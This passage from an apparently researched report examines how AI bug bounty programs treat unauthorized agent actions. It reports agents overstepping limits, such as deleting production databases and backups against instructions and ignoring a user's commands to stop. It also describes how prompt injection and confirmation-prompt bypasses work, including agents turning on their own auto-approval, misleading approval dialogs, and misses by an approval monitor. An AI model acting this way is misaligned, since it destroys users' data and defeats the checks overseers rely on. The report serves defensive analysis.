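1Password denied responsibility for the Comet attack on different grounds. According to Zenity, 1Password confirmed that the root cause was in how Perplexity's browser carried out instructions, not in 1Password's platform. Zenity co-founder Michael Bargury said, "This is not a bug. It is an inherent vulnerability in agentic systems." In his view, an attacker who hijacks an agent gains whatever access the user has given it.

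1Password's reason is stronger than OpenAI's. 1Password is in a similar position to the mail server in the inbox example, which received a request with genuine credentials and had no way to detect that a stranger had prompted it. A password manager might reduce the damage by requiring fresh proof of identity before it changes an account password, but only if the agent could not supply that proof too.

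Even if the weakness is inherent, as Bargury says, a vendor can still prevent some unauthorized actions. Perplexity could not eliminate prompt injection, but it could stop Comet from opening local files on its own. A vendor with exclusions like those of OpenAI and Microsoft could overlook this and conclude that there is no individual bug for which to reward a researcher.

### Which actions appear often, and which are missing

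Most public reports seem to involve leaks of private data or attacks that run unwanted code. Damianakis and Psounis name three vendor-confirmed exploits as examples: EchoLeak, code execution through the coding assistant GitHub Copilot (CVE-2025-53773), and an account takeover in an AI browser. Reports of changes to calendars and household devices are less common, and much of what is known about them comes from the Gemini study. Reports of completed purchases and messages sent in the victim's name are rarer still.

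This ranking is only an impression, because neither of the two large surveys counts cases by what the agent did. Damianakis and Psounis classify attacks by how the planted text is constructed and deliberately leave out the attacker's goal. Kumar and colleagues sort their records by features such as product type, attack route and whether anyone was harmed.

The ranking may also reflect which actions are easy to prove. A researcher can demonstrate a leak by showing that a harmless test phrase reached an outside server. Code execution has been a standard category of software flaw for decades, and a researcher can prove it by opening a calculator. Demonstrating a purchase requires a shop, a payment card and a way to avoid cheating anyone. Vendors may also be more likely to require confirmation before a payment than before displaying an image.

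Kumar and colleagues' public catalog is far from a random sample. It contains 487 records of events disclosed between 2022 and early September 2026. Of these, 285 are research demonstrations or responsibly reported flaws, and only 5 of those 285 involved real harm to anyone. One of the 5 was a research demonstration that ran code on the machines of 16 people who had not agreed to take part.

A single prolific author can also affect the results. Of the 336 records in which a generative AI system itself acted, 75 come from Rehberger's blog, Embrace The Red. Removing them raises the share of cases with real harm from 24 to 31 percent, but this change doesn't show whether agents have become more dangerous. Kumar and colleagues warn against using their counts to estimate how often agents fail, and they disclose that their employer sells security products for agents.

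Much of the paid research never appears in such a catalog. Google reported in its review of 2024 that it paid over $55,000 for more than 150 reports in the first year of its AI rewards. A live hacking event on language models produced only 35 reports but paid more than $87,000. Google named two of the event's findings, one with "From Prompt Injection to Data Exfiltration" in its title. By the end of 2025, Google's AI-related rewards had reached $890,000, according to TechRadar's *Google paid over $17 million to bug hunters in 2025*.

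Arghire's *Google Paid Out $458,000 at Live Hacking Event* reports 107 submissions at an October 2025 event covering AI, Android and Google Cloud. Google later put the event's total rewards at $566,000 "to date," presumably because it had judged more reports by then. Neither total shows how much Google paid for rogue actions.

Kumar and colleagues list 110 attacks or attempted attacks in the wild, 92 of which caused real harm. The list probably makes attacks look far more successful than they are, because a failed attack usually leaves no victim to report it, and companies seldom disclose attacks that their defenses stopped.

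Searching the web for planted instructions avoids some of this bias, but it counts text that an agent could read, and most of that text may never have caused an agent to do anything. Damianakis and Psounis cite a scan of 1.2 billion web addresses that found more than 12,000 injections, or about one per 100,000 addresses. They also cite a Google measurement in which malicious injections rose by 32 percent between November 2025 and February 2026.

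## When is getting past a confirmation prompt a vulnerability in itself?

Vendors usually accept a bypass as a vulnerability when their product should have asked the user for confirmation and didn't. They disagree about cases where the product asked and the user clicked "approve," but the prompt hid or left out what would happen next.

A confirmation prompt is often the only place where a product records the user's consent to a particular action. In the inbox example, nothing on the mail server shows whether the user wanted the bank's letter forwarded. If the assistant has to show the user who the recipient is and wait for a click, the log will contain the user's answer. If planted instructions get the assistant to send the letter without waiting, the action is unauthorized, because the product permits that tool call only after approval.

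*Safeguarding VS Code against prompt injections*, GitHub's 2025 post about the Copilot agent in Microsoft's code editor, describes confirmation as the "primary defense" against both prompt injection and the model's own errors. GitHub can't stop every model its users choose from following planted instructions, but it can add a missing confirmation prompt. A bypass therefore fits more easily into bounty programs like OpenAI's, which requires flaws that OpenAI can address in clear steps.

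Anthropic also separates the two problems in its advisories for Claude Code, its coding agent. It notes that an attacker needs a way to put untrusted content in front of the model, but it identifies the missing confirmation prompt as the flaw. A researcher presumably doesn't need a new kind of prompt injection to have a valid report.

### Missing and late prompts

GitHub's researcher tried to make Copilot do something malicious without any confirmation, and found several ways. One used a small browser inside the editor, which was meant for testing local websites but could also open outside ones. Copilot could use this browser without asking, so text planted in a GitHub issue could make it leak the user's access token through a web address. The editor now asks before this browser opens any new address.

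Copilot asked users to "keep" or "undo" each file edit only after it had saved the edit to disk, so any program that watched the file could act on the new contents before the user answered. In the researcher's demonstration, an edit to a settings file opened the calculator before he could review it. Undoing an edit can't reverse what a newly started program has already done.

### Rules for safe commands

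Coding agents would be tiresome to use if they asked for confirmation before every command, so developers exempt the harmless ones. The agent's software then has to parse each command and check whether it is on the safe list. If it parses one incorrectly, a dangerous command can run without a prompt.

This happened in Claude Code with `echo`, a command that normally only prints text. GitLab's *CVE-2025-54795* (2025) carries Anthropic's advisory, which attributes the bypass to "an error in command parsing" and credits Elad Beber of the security firm Cymulate. MITRE's *CVE-2025-54795* (2025), the official record, lists 1.0.20 as the first fixed version.

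The same type of error came back twice within six months. GitLab's *CVE-2025-58764* (2025), which credits NVIDIA's AI Red Team, concerns the text-search command `rg`, and GitLab's *CVE-2026-24887* (2026) concerns the file-search command `find`. Anthropic patched both, but the command language is complicated enough that a correct rule for one command gives little assurance that the rule for the next is correct.

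A safe list can also be too broad, even when the software reads it correctly. OSV's *GHSA-x5gv-jw7f-j6xj* (2025) describes a list in Claude Code that let the agent read a file and send its contents over the network without asking the user. The severity score includes no effect on the integrity of the user's data, so this was a disclosure rather than an unauthorized action in the strict sense.

GitHub's researcher found two problems in Copilot's tool for fetching web pages. The tool skipped confirmation for sites on a list Microsoft had created for a different feature, and it matched addresses against a text pattern without properly parsing them, so an attacker's site could pass as one of Microsoft's. GitHub and the editor's developers stopped using that list for the tool and made it require confirmation for new addresses.

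### Agents that change their own settings

A more serious bypass lets the agent switch off its own confirmation prompts. According to GitHub, Johann Rehberger reported that planted instructions could make Copilot turn on auto-approval in a project's settings file. Markus Vervier of Persistent Security independently reported a similar flaw. Wiz's *CVE-2025-53773* traces the vulnerability to Copilot's ability to change the settings file without approval.

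The official record, MITRE's *CVE-2025-53773*, does not mention that the attack involved approval settings. It uses Microsoft's wording to describe a command injection flaw that lets an attacker run code locally, with a severity score of 7.8 out of 10. A search of vulnerability records for confirmation bypasses would therefore miss one of the best-known examples.

After the first unapproved edit, every later command can run without a prompt, and the settings look as if the user had chosen auto-approval. A triage team therefore needs to know who changed the setting as well as its current value. GitHub responded by stopping the agent from editing files outside the open project. That rule alone wouldn't protect a settings file inside the project, so GitHub was also testing a mandatory confirmation for edits to sensitive files.

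The code editor Cursor had a related gap. According to NVD's *CVE-2025-54135* (2025), Cursor asked before editing certain configuration files but not before creating them. One such file lists a project's MCP servers, which determines the outside tools Cursor starts. If a project didn't have this file, planted instructions could make the agent create it and use it to run code. The agent could therefore give itself new abilities without changing any approval setting. SecurityWeek reported a severity score of 8.6 and credited Aim Labs with finding the flaw. Cursor fixed it in version 1.3.9.

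OSV's *GHSA-mmgp-wc2j-qcv7* (2026) describes how Claude Code read a project's settings file before deciding whether to ask if the user trusted the project. A malicious project could use that file to select the mode that bypasses permissions, and Claude Code would then skip the question. The attacker didn't need the agent to edit the file. Anthropic fixed this flaw, CVE-2026-33068, in version 2.1.53.

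### Fixed checks and model judgments

All these checks followed fixed rules, though some of the rules were wrong. Chrome's browsing agent, as Parker describes it, uses a fixed list to trigger the prompt for banks and other sensitive sites, but it relies on a model's judgment before a purchase or message, when it only "will try to pause."

This difference affects what a researcher has to prove. If the agent opens a listed bank's site without asking, one recorded instance shows that Chrome broke its own rule. If the agent sends a message without asking, Google could treat this as an expected error from an imperfect classifier. The researcher would have a stronger case with a planted page that reliably causes the error.

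A fixed list can't cover every site where an action matters, and the Claude Code advisories show that fixed rules can fail repeatedly. But a parsing error gives the same result whenever the same command is run, so engineers can reproduce it and test a patch. A model can detect a dangerous action that nobody put on a list, but it sometimes misses one that a simple rule would have caught.

Help Net Security's *Anthropic trims action approval loop, lets Claude Code make the call* reported in March 2026 that Claude Code asked for approval by default before every file write and shell command. Anthropic's new auto mode instead uses a second model to approve or block most risky actions. Read-only tools and edits inside the project skip this check.

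In Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, John Hughes explains that the second model sees the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but not the agent's explanations or the contents of files and web pages. Text planted in a file or web page therefore can't influence it directly. The model first makes a quick yes-or-no decision that errs toward blocking. If it flags an action, it reasons through the case before making a final decision.

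Under its instructions, anything the agent chooses by itself is unauthorized until the user says otherwise, so "clean up my branches" doesn't authorize deleting a batch of them. This is close to this report's definition of an unauthorized action, but it is difficult to apply. In Anthropic's tests, the full system blocked only 0.4 percent of 10,000 ordinary tool calls but missed 17 percent of 52 actions in which the agent had really gone too far.

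With so few examples, the true miss rate could plausibly be from about 9 to 30 percent. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the model identified the danger but wrongly inferred that the user had agreed to it. For example, when a user asked Claude to "clean up the PR" (a proposed set of code changes), the model treated this as permission to overwrite the project's history.

### Approving a misleading question

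People can make the same mistake if a prompt leaves out important information. Wiz's *GhostApproval* describes an attack that used symbolic links, which are files that point to other files. A malicious project contained a harmlessly named link to a sensitive file elsewhere on the computer. The user approved what looked like a small edit to the project, and the agent changed the sensitive file.

In Wiz's account, which ThreatCluster reproduces, Claude Code recognized in its reasoning that the file was a link to its own settings. It left this information, which the user needed, out of the confirmation prompt and asked only, "Make this edit to project_settings.json?" Amazon Q, Amazon's coding agent, also recognized the link but wrote to the file before offering the user an "Undo" button.

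Wiz reported the problem to six companies in early 2026. Amazon, Cursor and Google fixed it, and Cursor's flaw received a critical severity rating. Augment and Windsurf acknowledged the reports but had not released a fix when Wiz published its findings, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *GhostApproval Flaw Hits Six Major AI Coding Assistants*. Anthropic rejected the report.

Anthropic told Wiz that the scenario "falls outside our current threat model," because users must confirm that they trust a folder before starting Claude Code there. According to Infosecurity Magazine's summary, the company's position is that a user who trusts the folder and then approves the edit is responsible for that decision. The argument has some merit, since a malicious project may have other ways to run code on a developer's computer once the developer trusts it.

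But Claude Code asked the user to approve the edit even though the user had already trusted the folder, which would have been pointless if trusting the folder authorized the edit. The user also approved a change to the file named in the prompt, but Claude Code changed a different one. Wiz classified this as misrepresentation of critical information in the user interface, a standard type of software weakness. That seems right, because the user could not have discovered the true target by reading the prompt carefully.

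Anthropic later said, according to Forkast, that it had added a warning about symbolic links on February 5, 2026, nine days before it received the report. Forkast dates the warning to version 2.1.32, but Wiz's table lists the later version 2.1.42 beside the rejection. If Wiz tested that version, the warning apparently did not appear in its test. Forkast also reports a CVE number and a patch in version 2.1.64. Wiz's table lists neither, so they may belong to a related flaw.

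Attackers can also falsify the prompt itself. Infosecurity Magazine's *New “Lies-in-the-Loop” Attack Undermines AI Safety Dialogs* described demonstrations in which attackers altered the content of Claude Code's approval dialogs. Copilot Chat did not properly sanitize formatted text, so attackers could plant elements that misled the user. A user who approves such a dialog is agreeing to the attacker's description of the action.

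### Trusting a folder

The question that opens a Claude Code session covers far more than a single edit, and Anthropic has treated the question's wording as a security flaw. It used to read, "Do you trust the files in this folder?" In an advisory published on GitLab, *GHSA-ph6w-f82w-28w6* (2025), Anthropic acknowledged that users might not realize a "yes" allowed Claude Code to execute those files without asking again. The advisory's severity score was 8.8. Anthropic reworded the question and thanked the researcher who reported it.

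In May 2026, the security firm Adversa AI reported that the newer dialog no longer mentioned code execution. SecurityWeek quotes the dialog as, "Quick safety check: Is this a project you created or one you trust?" Adversa AI found three project settings that could start programs without another prompt once the user said yes. Anthropic declined the report, reasoning that a user who trusts a folder consents to the project's full configuration.

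Adversa AI didn't dispute that vendors can put the boundary there, but argued that the consent was uninformed because the dialog didn't explain what the user was permitting. In its 2025 advisory, Anthropic treated almost the same omission as a vulnerability, which supports this argument. Anthropic documents a separate approval prompt for tool servers that a project defines, but this wouldn't help a user whose project started a program through a setting that triggers no prompt.

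Other vendors explain the decision in varying detail. According to Help Net Security's *One keypress is all it takes to compromise four AI coding tools*, Google's Gemini CLI lists the project's tool servers by name, Cursor's command-line tool mentions them only in general terms, and GitHub's doesn't mention them. All three tools and Claude Code select "trust" by default. When Claude Code runs on an automated build server, it shows no dialog, so any consent has to come from whoever set up the build server.

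The security firm Mindgard points out in *Approve Once, Exploit Forever* that Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex CLI and Gemini CLI continue to trust a folder after its contents change. An attacker who later gets a malicious change into the project therefore benefits from the user's earlier approval. Mindgard says all three vendors confirmed that this behavior is intended. Asking again after every change would keep the approval more current, but developers would see many more prompts.

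Microsoft has faced the same objection over its code editor, in an attack that doesn't require an AI agent. The security firm Jamf documented a campaign in which attackers posed as recruiters and persuaded developers to open malicious projects. If a developer chose to trust the project, the editor could run commands it contained. Visual Studio Magazine's *VS Code Team Member Blames User Trust Decisions in Repo-Based Attacks* (2026) reports that Daniel Imms, who works on the editor, defended the design in an online discussion by arguing that "it's really on the user" to heed the warning.

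Imms kept the warning general because other developers' extensions can run code from a project, so the editor doesn't have full information about what will happen after the click. Critics replied that people click through general warnings without understanding them, and one commenter who had used the editor for years still didn't know precisely what its restricted mode did.

Imms also said Microsoft planned to change the default for automatic tasks, and he suggested opening system and temporary folders in restricted mode without prompting the user. These changes would give users fewer decisions to make, but they wouldn't protect someone who chooses to trust a malicious project. Imms noted that with AI tools, the most suspicious thing in such a project might be instructions planted in a text file.

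### How often people approve

Anthropic has published evidence that a click often doesn't reflect a decision, although the vendors' argument assumes that it usually does. *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97 percent of Claude Code's permission prompts. Anthropic's earlier post put the figure at 93 percent. By contrast, users reject 39 percent of the plans that Claude presents for approval.

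The approval rate alone is weak evidence about whether users notice danger. If nearly all prompts concern harmless commands, a perfectly careful user would approve nearly all of them. The comparison with plans is also inconclusive, since a user may reject a plan because it is inefficient or based on a misunderstanding of the task. Anthropic needed to know how users respond to a dangerous prompt.

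It hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor and had them do coding work in a test environment. At one point, the software replaced the text of an ordinary prompt with a clearly dangerous command, which it never actually ran. Only 143 testers, or 13.6 percent, refused it. Auto mode blocked 937 of the same 1,053 commands, or 89 percent. Anthropic's figures imply the following overlap:

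| | Auto mode blocked it | Auto mode allowed it |
|---|---|---|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 |

Adding a human reviewer to auto mode would have caught only six more commands, and 110 would still have gone through. The testers also became less careful over time, refusing about 17 percent of dangerous commands early in a session but only about 5 percent after 50 or more prompts.

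The testers may have been less careful than ordinary users because they weren't protecting their own code, but they also knew someone was evaluating them, which might have made them more careful. Anthropic also had a commercial reason to show that its replacement for manual approval worked better. Even so, these problems would have to be very large for a 13.6 percent refusal rate to be evidence of reliable review.

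Anthropic's evidence from real use is harder to interpret. Among sessions that its safety systems had flagged, 6.3 percent of those with manual approval and 2.4 percent of those in auto mode contained a severe action that the user hadn't explicitly requested. Another model graded the sessions, and because users chose their own modes, the two groups may have been doing different work.

The experiment weakens both sides' arguments about consent. Most testers approved a plainly dangerous action, so it is hard to treat a click as proof that the user understood what they were approving. But those testers saw an accurate description of the command, so better wording in a trust dialog might not change many decisions. Adversa AI's proposed remedy could help attentive users give better-informed consent but do little for everyone else.

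A reviewer can still usefully distinguish an inattentive user from an inaccurate prompt. The vendor controls what the prompt displays, and anyone can compare that text with what the agent did. By this test, Wiz's report describes a vulnerability even if most users would also have approved the correct filename. A vague folder warning is harder to judge, because it may omit a consequence without saying anything false.

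Anthropic treated a click as the user's decision when it declined the Wiz and Adversa AI reports, but when promoting auto mode, it argued that many users click reflexively. A company can still hold users responsible for choices it knows they make carelessly, but then a click shows who bears the risk and little about what the user intended.

### Turning prompts off

A user who deliberately switches off all prompts has consented more clearly than one who approves a misleading question. Claude Code's command-line option for this is called `--dangerously-skip-permissions`, which is hard to misunderstand. If the agent then acts without asking, the missing prompt isn't a vulnerability. But agreeing to work without prompts doesn't mean agreeing to let the agent follow instructions that a stranger plants in a web page. If the agent follows them, its action can still be unauthorized and might qualify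 under a rule about hijacked agents.

Narrower auto-approval rules are harder to judge. As of June 2026, 49.5 percent of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had manually created a rule that let some shell commands run without a prompt. Anthropic says that 5 percent allow any shell command and another 43 percent allow programs such as Python to run any code, which it considers essentially the same. It doesn't say clearly whether these are percentages of all users or only of those who created rules.

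Someone who allows Python to run a few tests may not realize that Python can also delete files or send data to a server. Anthropic seems to recognize that such a broad rule isn't informed consent to everything it permits, because auto mode ignores these rules while it is active. Specific rules, such as one allowing a program that tidies code, still apply.

Many people now use auto-approval without having chosen it. On August 14, 2026, Anthropic made auto mode the default in new Claude Code sessions for individual subscribers and small teams who had not already set another mode. On October 22, it announced that it would do the same in most of its other Claude apps the following week. A user who never opens the settings can hardly have accepted the risk the way someone who typed `--dangerously-skip-permissions` did.

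Anthropic reports that none of 720 attacks using planted instructions succeeded against three Claude models in auto mode. Trajectory Labs, a testing firm commissioned by Anthropic, ran 72 attack scenarios ten times each. But the newest Claude models had an average attack success rate of 0.09 percent even with prompts and additional safeguards switched off. At that rate, fewer than one of 720 attempts would be expected to succeed, so the test is much stronger evidence about the models than about auto mode. Willison (2026) noted a reported way to break auto mode with Claude Opus 5 in September, about a month after it became the default.

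Auto mode also changes what a researcher can report. When Claude Code asked about each command, a command that ran without a prompt was evidence of a bypass. In auto mode, most commands run without a prompt by design, so the researcher has to show that the second model should have blocked the action. Anthropic warns users that such a model will sometimes be wrong. Auto mode still returns to manual approval after it blocks three actions in a row or twenty in a session, so an attack that prevented this would again break a fixed rule.

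## What happens when no attacker was involved?

Users can lose data or money when an agent misunderstands them, and most bounty rules don't cover reports of this. In Google's example, a user tells an agent to "email Mike about the project update," and the agent picks the wrong Mike and sends him sensitive information. Díaz and colleagues attribute the error to "the agent's interpretation, not external compromise," but still count it as a rogue action. Google's AI bounty pays for rogue actions but defines them as attacks. The email to Mike is an attacker-free case, meaning an unauthorized action caused by the agent's own misreading, error or overeagerness, with no hostile input.

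### The wrong Mike

Suppose the user knows two Mikes, a colleague on the project and a customer who doesn't know that the project is late. The agent searches the contacts for "Mike," finds both, and calls the send-mail tool with the customer's address. The credential is genuine and the recipient is real, so the mail server sends the message.

How bad the mistake is depends on what the agent could have known. If the last ten emails about the project all went to the colleague, the request was clear and the agent misread it. If the user writes to both Mikes about the project, a human assistant would have had to ask. Díaz and colleagues suggest that developers consider how an agent handles ambiguous instructions and whether it can request clarification. An outsider could identify the lack of any way to ask as a design fault, but if the agent could have asked and guessed instead, it showed poor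 judgment, which is harder to report as a bug.

SecurityWeek's summary of Google's AI bounty lists two categories that might fit the email, changes to a victim's account or data and leaks of sensitive information without the user's approval, but both describe attacks. The program also excludes "alignment issues." The 2025 risk paper uses "alignment" to mean that an agent's actions "reasonably match user intent," especially when the agent interprets ambiguous instructions or processes untrusted inputs. Emailing the wrong Mike is an alignment issue in that sense, but so is obeying a stranger's email, for which Google pays its highest AI rewards. The exclusion must therefore be narrower than the paper's definition, and probably covers only misbehavior that nobody provoked.

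Google's stated reason for the exclusion doesn't quite fit the email either. Google told researchers that it doesn't consider a reward program "the right format for addressing content-related issues." That describes a chatbot's false answer better than a sent email, which is an action. Telling two Mikes apart may take long-term training, like the content problems that Kotsovinos and Flynn discussed. But Google could make the product show the recipient's full name and address before it sends an email, and that wouldn't require any retraining.

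A better explanation for the gap, though not one Google has given, is that it makes some sense for the bounty to cover less than the risk paper. The paper is advice for people who build agents, and they have to prevent harmful actions whatever the cause. A bounty pays outsiders for information the company lacks. Google can put two Mikes in a test account itself, and its users can report mistakes through the feedback button. Using the same name for both is still confusing, particularly since Google's self-assessment for agent developers lists accidental causes, such as a reasoning error, before malicious ones.

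Other security guidance has a similar gap. Cyera, which sells data security products, argues in *The Helpful Agent Problem Part I* that the main lists of threats to agents mostly assume an attacker. According to Cyera, all seven failure modes that Microsoft added to its taxonomy of agent failures in 2026 involve an attacker. Cyera found an exception in the "Rogue Agents" entry on the 2026 list of top risks from OWASP, a nonprofit that publishes software security guidance. That entry covers harmful drift in an agent's behavior without an attacker's active control.

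### Microsoft's and OpenAI's rules without an attacker

Microsoft's severity classification excludes an agent's email to the wrong Mike more clearly than Google's rules do. For prompt injection and other ways of manipulating a model's response, every security impact Microsoft lists begins with "Allows an attacker to." The listed impact closest to an unauthorized action is performing privileged actions "on behalf of another user." An agent that emails the wrong Mike is acting for its own user, and nobody gains any new ability.

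In the same document's section on content, Microsoft does acknowledge that AI output may depart from its principles "due to system malfunctions or malicious use." But the categories in that section are kinds of content, such as hate speech and election misinformation. Microsoft therefore has categories for attacks that cause actions and for malfunctions that produce harmful text, but none for a malfunction that sends an email or deletes a file. A researcher could still report such a malfunction, but wouldn't know how Microsoft would judge it, because Microsoft reserves the right to classify anything the document doesn't cover at its own discretion.

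OpenAI's rules are less restrictive, because the clause on other harmful actions doesn't mention an attacker or set a minimum success rate. An occasional mistake might therefore qualify if the harm is plausible and material. OpenAI also decides case by case whether to reward flaws outside its listed categories that "facilitate direct paths to user harm" and have discrete remedies.

The program's detailed rules are ambiguous about whether an issue can qualify without an attacker. SecurityWeek reports that they cover design and implementation issues that could lead to material harm, which would include a missing confirmation before a deletion. But they describe the problems in agents as "abuse risks," and a general rule requires that an attacker be able to abuse the issue. For tool connections, the technology news site DIGIT reports that OpenAI wants reports of flaws that let a connection be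 "tricked, misconfigured, or bypassed" in ways that cause real-world harm. A connection can be misconfigured without an attacker, but one of DIGIT's examples of harm is an action taken under someone else's account, which suggests that OpenAI was thinking mainly of intruders.

In the wrong Mike case, a researcher would have to convince OpenAI that sending confidential information to a customer is material harm, that OpenAI could fix the problem with a specific change, and that an attacker could exploit it. The first two seem achievable. It is hard to predict how strictly OpenAI's reviewers would apply the third, because the announcement includes no example of a report that would qualify under the clause on other harmful actions.

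OpenAI removed the Chat with Code plugin in 2023 in response to an apparent accident, but the complaint came up on public forums rather than through its bug bounty program.

### Accidents in 2025 and 2026

AI agents have caused serious damage without an attacker. In July 2025, Replit's coding agent deleted the live database of Jason Lemkin, a software investor, during a freeze when he had told it not to change anything. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, apologized publicly and said the company would separate development databases from live ones.

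A similar accident happened at PocketOS, a small company whose software helps car rental firms manage reservations, payments and vehicles. On April 24, 2026, its coding agent, Cursor running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, deleted the company's production database and backups in nine seconds, according to Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'*. Some rental firms could not find records for customers arriving to pick up cars.

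Techzine's *AI agent deleted production environment after acting autonomously* explains how this happened. The agent was working in a staging environment, a copy of the system for testing, when it ran into a problem with credentials. It looked for its own solution and used an access token that PocketOS had meant for a limited purpose, but that gave broad control over the company's account at Railway, its cloud provider. The agent deleted a storage volume with one call. Railway kept the backups on the same volume, so they were deleted too, and the latest remaining restore point was months old.

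The Indian Express' *‘No warning, no confirmation’* reports that the agent acted without a confirmation prompt or any warning that the volume held production data. PocketOS restored a partial backup but still had significant gaps. Its founder, Jer Crane, contacted lawyers and published his account on X. He blamed the industry for connecting agents to live systems faster than it was making those connections safe. Of the written rules given to agents, he said, "System prompts are advisory, not enforcing."

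Reports disagree about what the agent had been asked to do. Business Today's *It took 9 seconds* (2026) says it misinterpreted a command to "clean up unused resources," which would be a misreading like the wrong Mike. But the same article quotes the agent's own message to Crane, "you never asked me to delete anything," which agrees with the other reports that the agent chose to delete. The deletion was probably the agent's own idea, because a model writes its explanation afterwards from the record of the conversation, which makes the explanation weak evidence of why the agent acted but better evidence of what the record contained.

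The difference affects whether the action was unauthorized. If someone had told the agent to remove unused resources, Crane would have authorized some deletions and the dispute would be about which ones. Without such an instruction, no reading of the task covered deleting a volume. Besides misjudging its authority, the agent wrongly guessed that the deletion would affect only the staging environment.

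In another case, a developer asked Claude Code to repair and test copies of some files and leave the working originals alone. TechRadar's *'I broke something'* reports that ten of the eleven repair jobs went smoothly. The last involved a test folder containing 614 Windows junctions, which look like ordinary folders but point to other locations, in this case the developer's live files. When the agent cleaned out the test folder, it followed the junctions and deleted 48,218 live files along with about 7,300 files it was supposed to remove. It also destroyed the stored history the developer would have needed to recover the live files.

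The developer described this on Reddit, where most commenters blamed him for keeping no remote backup. A backup would have made it easier to recover the files, but the deletion would still have been unauthorized, because he had told the agent to leave the originals alone. His account is hard to check. TechRadar's *48,000 files deleted in 103 seconds* (September 2026) notes that the Reddit post has since been deleted, and its headline says only that Claude Code "allegedly" deleted the files.

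William Baude, a law professor at the University of Chicago, had a less damaging accident in late 2026. According to NDTV's *Professor Asked Claude For Help. It Deleted His Lecture Notes Instead*, he asked Claude to update the page numbers in an old set of lecture notes and went to lunch. He returned to a message saying that Claude had accidentally deleted his current syllabus and a year of class notes. It had found one wrong page number and hadn't corrected it. Baude restored everything from Dropbox's version history and posted the story as a public service announcement. The Tom's Hardware headline, *Rogue AI tasked with renumbering pages accidentally deletes law professor's entire syllabus*, uses "rogue" much as Google's risk papers would.

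In February 2026, Summer Yue, who works on AI safety at Meta, gave the assistant OpenClaw access to her Gmail account after it had worked correctly on a test account. 24tv.ua's *Claude Code удалил 48 000 файлов пользователя без его согласия* reports that the agent began deleting and archiving hundreds of emails in her main mailbox despite her commands to stop. Whatever she had originally approved, the deletions after her first "stop" were unauthorized. A user's wishes are rarely this easy to prove after an accident, but Yue put hers in writing while the agent was acting.

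These accidents still happen with newer models. *«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я» — так ИИ сообщил о своей ошибке* (Antipov, 2026) describes a case from July in which Claude Opus 5 mistook a production environment for a test one and destroyed the database. Backups saved only part of the data. As at PocketOS, the agent had enough access to do serious damage when it was wrong about which environment it was in.

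In 2026, OpenAI's and Anthropic's own agents carried out break-ins during security tests. Both companies treated these as incidents and published accounts of what went wrong. The companies were the agents' users in those tests, so the break-ins are a poor guide to how a bounty panel would judge a case in which a customer lost files.

### How often agents overstep

Cyera's *Agent-Inflicted Damage* collected more than 7,200 public reports of AI security and operational incidents and verified 344 business-relevant cases among them, dating from September 2023 to May 2026. In 188 of those cases, or 55 percent, an autonomous AI system caused harm without any outside attacker.

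РИАМО's *ИИ-агенты навредили компаниям в 188 случаях без взлома*, a Russian news report on the study, adds that the researchers recorded actual damage in 137 cases, 65 of them from deleted data. In nearly all cases, the agent had access to a command line or code repository and did not ask for confirmation before running dangerous commands. In one case, an internal agent at Amazon's cloud business disabled part of a live environment, taking a service down for about 13 hours.

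These numbers show that agents can cause harm without an attacker, but they can't be used as a failure rate because nobody knows how many tasks agents completed without trouble in the same period. Public reports also favor dramatic losses, so a deleted database is more likely to appear than an email to the wrong person, which the sender may never notice. The 55 percent share depends heavily on what Cyera set out to collect. Kumar and colleagues' catalog, for example, also includes research demonstrations. Cyera has a commercial interest in the subject, since it sells a product called Agent Guardian.

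Anthropic's figures for severe, unrequested actions in flagged Claude Code sessions are closer to a rate. But flagged sessions are more likely to contain such actions, so the rate across all sessions is probably much lower. The model that graded the sessions would also have had to make the same difficult judgments about the user's intent that the agents got wrong.

A better test would give agents ordinary tasks with known limits and count the actions that exceed them. The September accident suggests it could include folders that point elsewhere, test systems that resemble live ones, and contacts who share a name. A clean test environment would miss most of these problems, as Yue's experience with her test mailbox suggests.

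### Arguments against paying

The simplest objection to paying bounties for these mistakes is that bounties exist to find flaws before an adversary does. A vendor that pays for a report of a new attack can fix the flaw before criminals use it. When an agent confuses one Mike with another, no adversary is waiting to exploit the error. The vendor will also learn of the mistake from complaints and feedback without paying for it, often with better evidence of how the user was working.

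Intent is also much easier to dispute when there is no attacker. In the inbox example, no sensible reading of "summarize my inbox" includes forwarding the bank's letter to a stranger. But an agent that emails the customer called Mike has done something close to what the user asked. A researcher who owns the test account can later claim to have meant the colleague, and the vendor cannot check. Researchers could then earn bounties by writing vague requests and claiming that whatever the agent did was not what they meant.

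A researcher can still show an error without proving what the user meant. Suppose they set up 100 identical test accounts, each with the same past emails and the same two contacts named Mike, a colleague and a customer, and send the agent the same request in each. If the agent writes to the colleague 80 times and the customer 20 times without ever asking which Mike was meant, at least 20 emails went to the wrong person, whichever Mike the researcher had in mind. The vendor could still object that the request was unfair, but it couldn't claim that the agent had understood it.

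An accident noticed in everyday use is harder to reproduce than an attack, because an attacker can keep rewriting a text until it works reliably. If an agent deletes the wrong file once in 10,000 tasks, staff would need about 30,000 runs for a 95 percent chance of seeing the mistake. But if the product handles a million tasks a day, the mistake happens about 100 times a day. An outside researcher would therefore be very unlikely to see it, while the vendor could easily find it in its own records if it looked.

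Those 100 accidents a day would also produce many duplicate reports. Each user would have lost different files in a different task, and could reasonably think they had found something new. Google had the same problem with jailbreaks and planned research grants partly to learn how to recognize duplicates. A program that paid for any mistaken action would probably receive even more reports than one that paid for jailbreaks, because users would run into mistakes without trying to cause them.

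### Arguments for paying

The best argument for paying is that the product has the same defect whatever triggered it. If an agent can permanently delete a database without anyone's approval, the missing approval step is a defect whether the deletion began with a planted email or the agent's bad guess. Security teams already think this way about access checks. If a customer opens their account and sees another customer's messages, the company has a vulnerability, even though the customer had no bad intentions.

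This view also answers much of the objection about duplicates, since losses through the same delete tool with the same missing approval prompt come from one flaw. Staff also wouldn't have to wait for the agent to repeat the mistake. They could ask it to delete a test file and see whether the product stops for approval.

It is hard to decide when a check is "missing," because developers leave out many confirmations on purpose. In Google's own guidance, which could serve as a standard, Díaz and colleagues recommend explicit confirmation for critical or irreversible actions, such as deleting large amounts of data, authorizing significant payments or changing security settings. The PocketOS deletion clearly meets that description. An ordinary email is a less clear case, although it can't be taken back and may contain something sensitive that the user doesn't notice until it reaches the wrong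 person.

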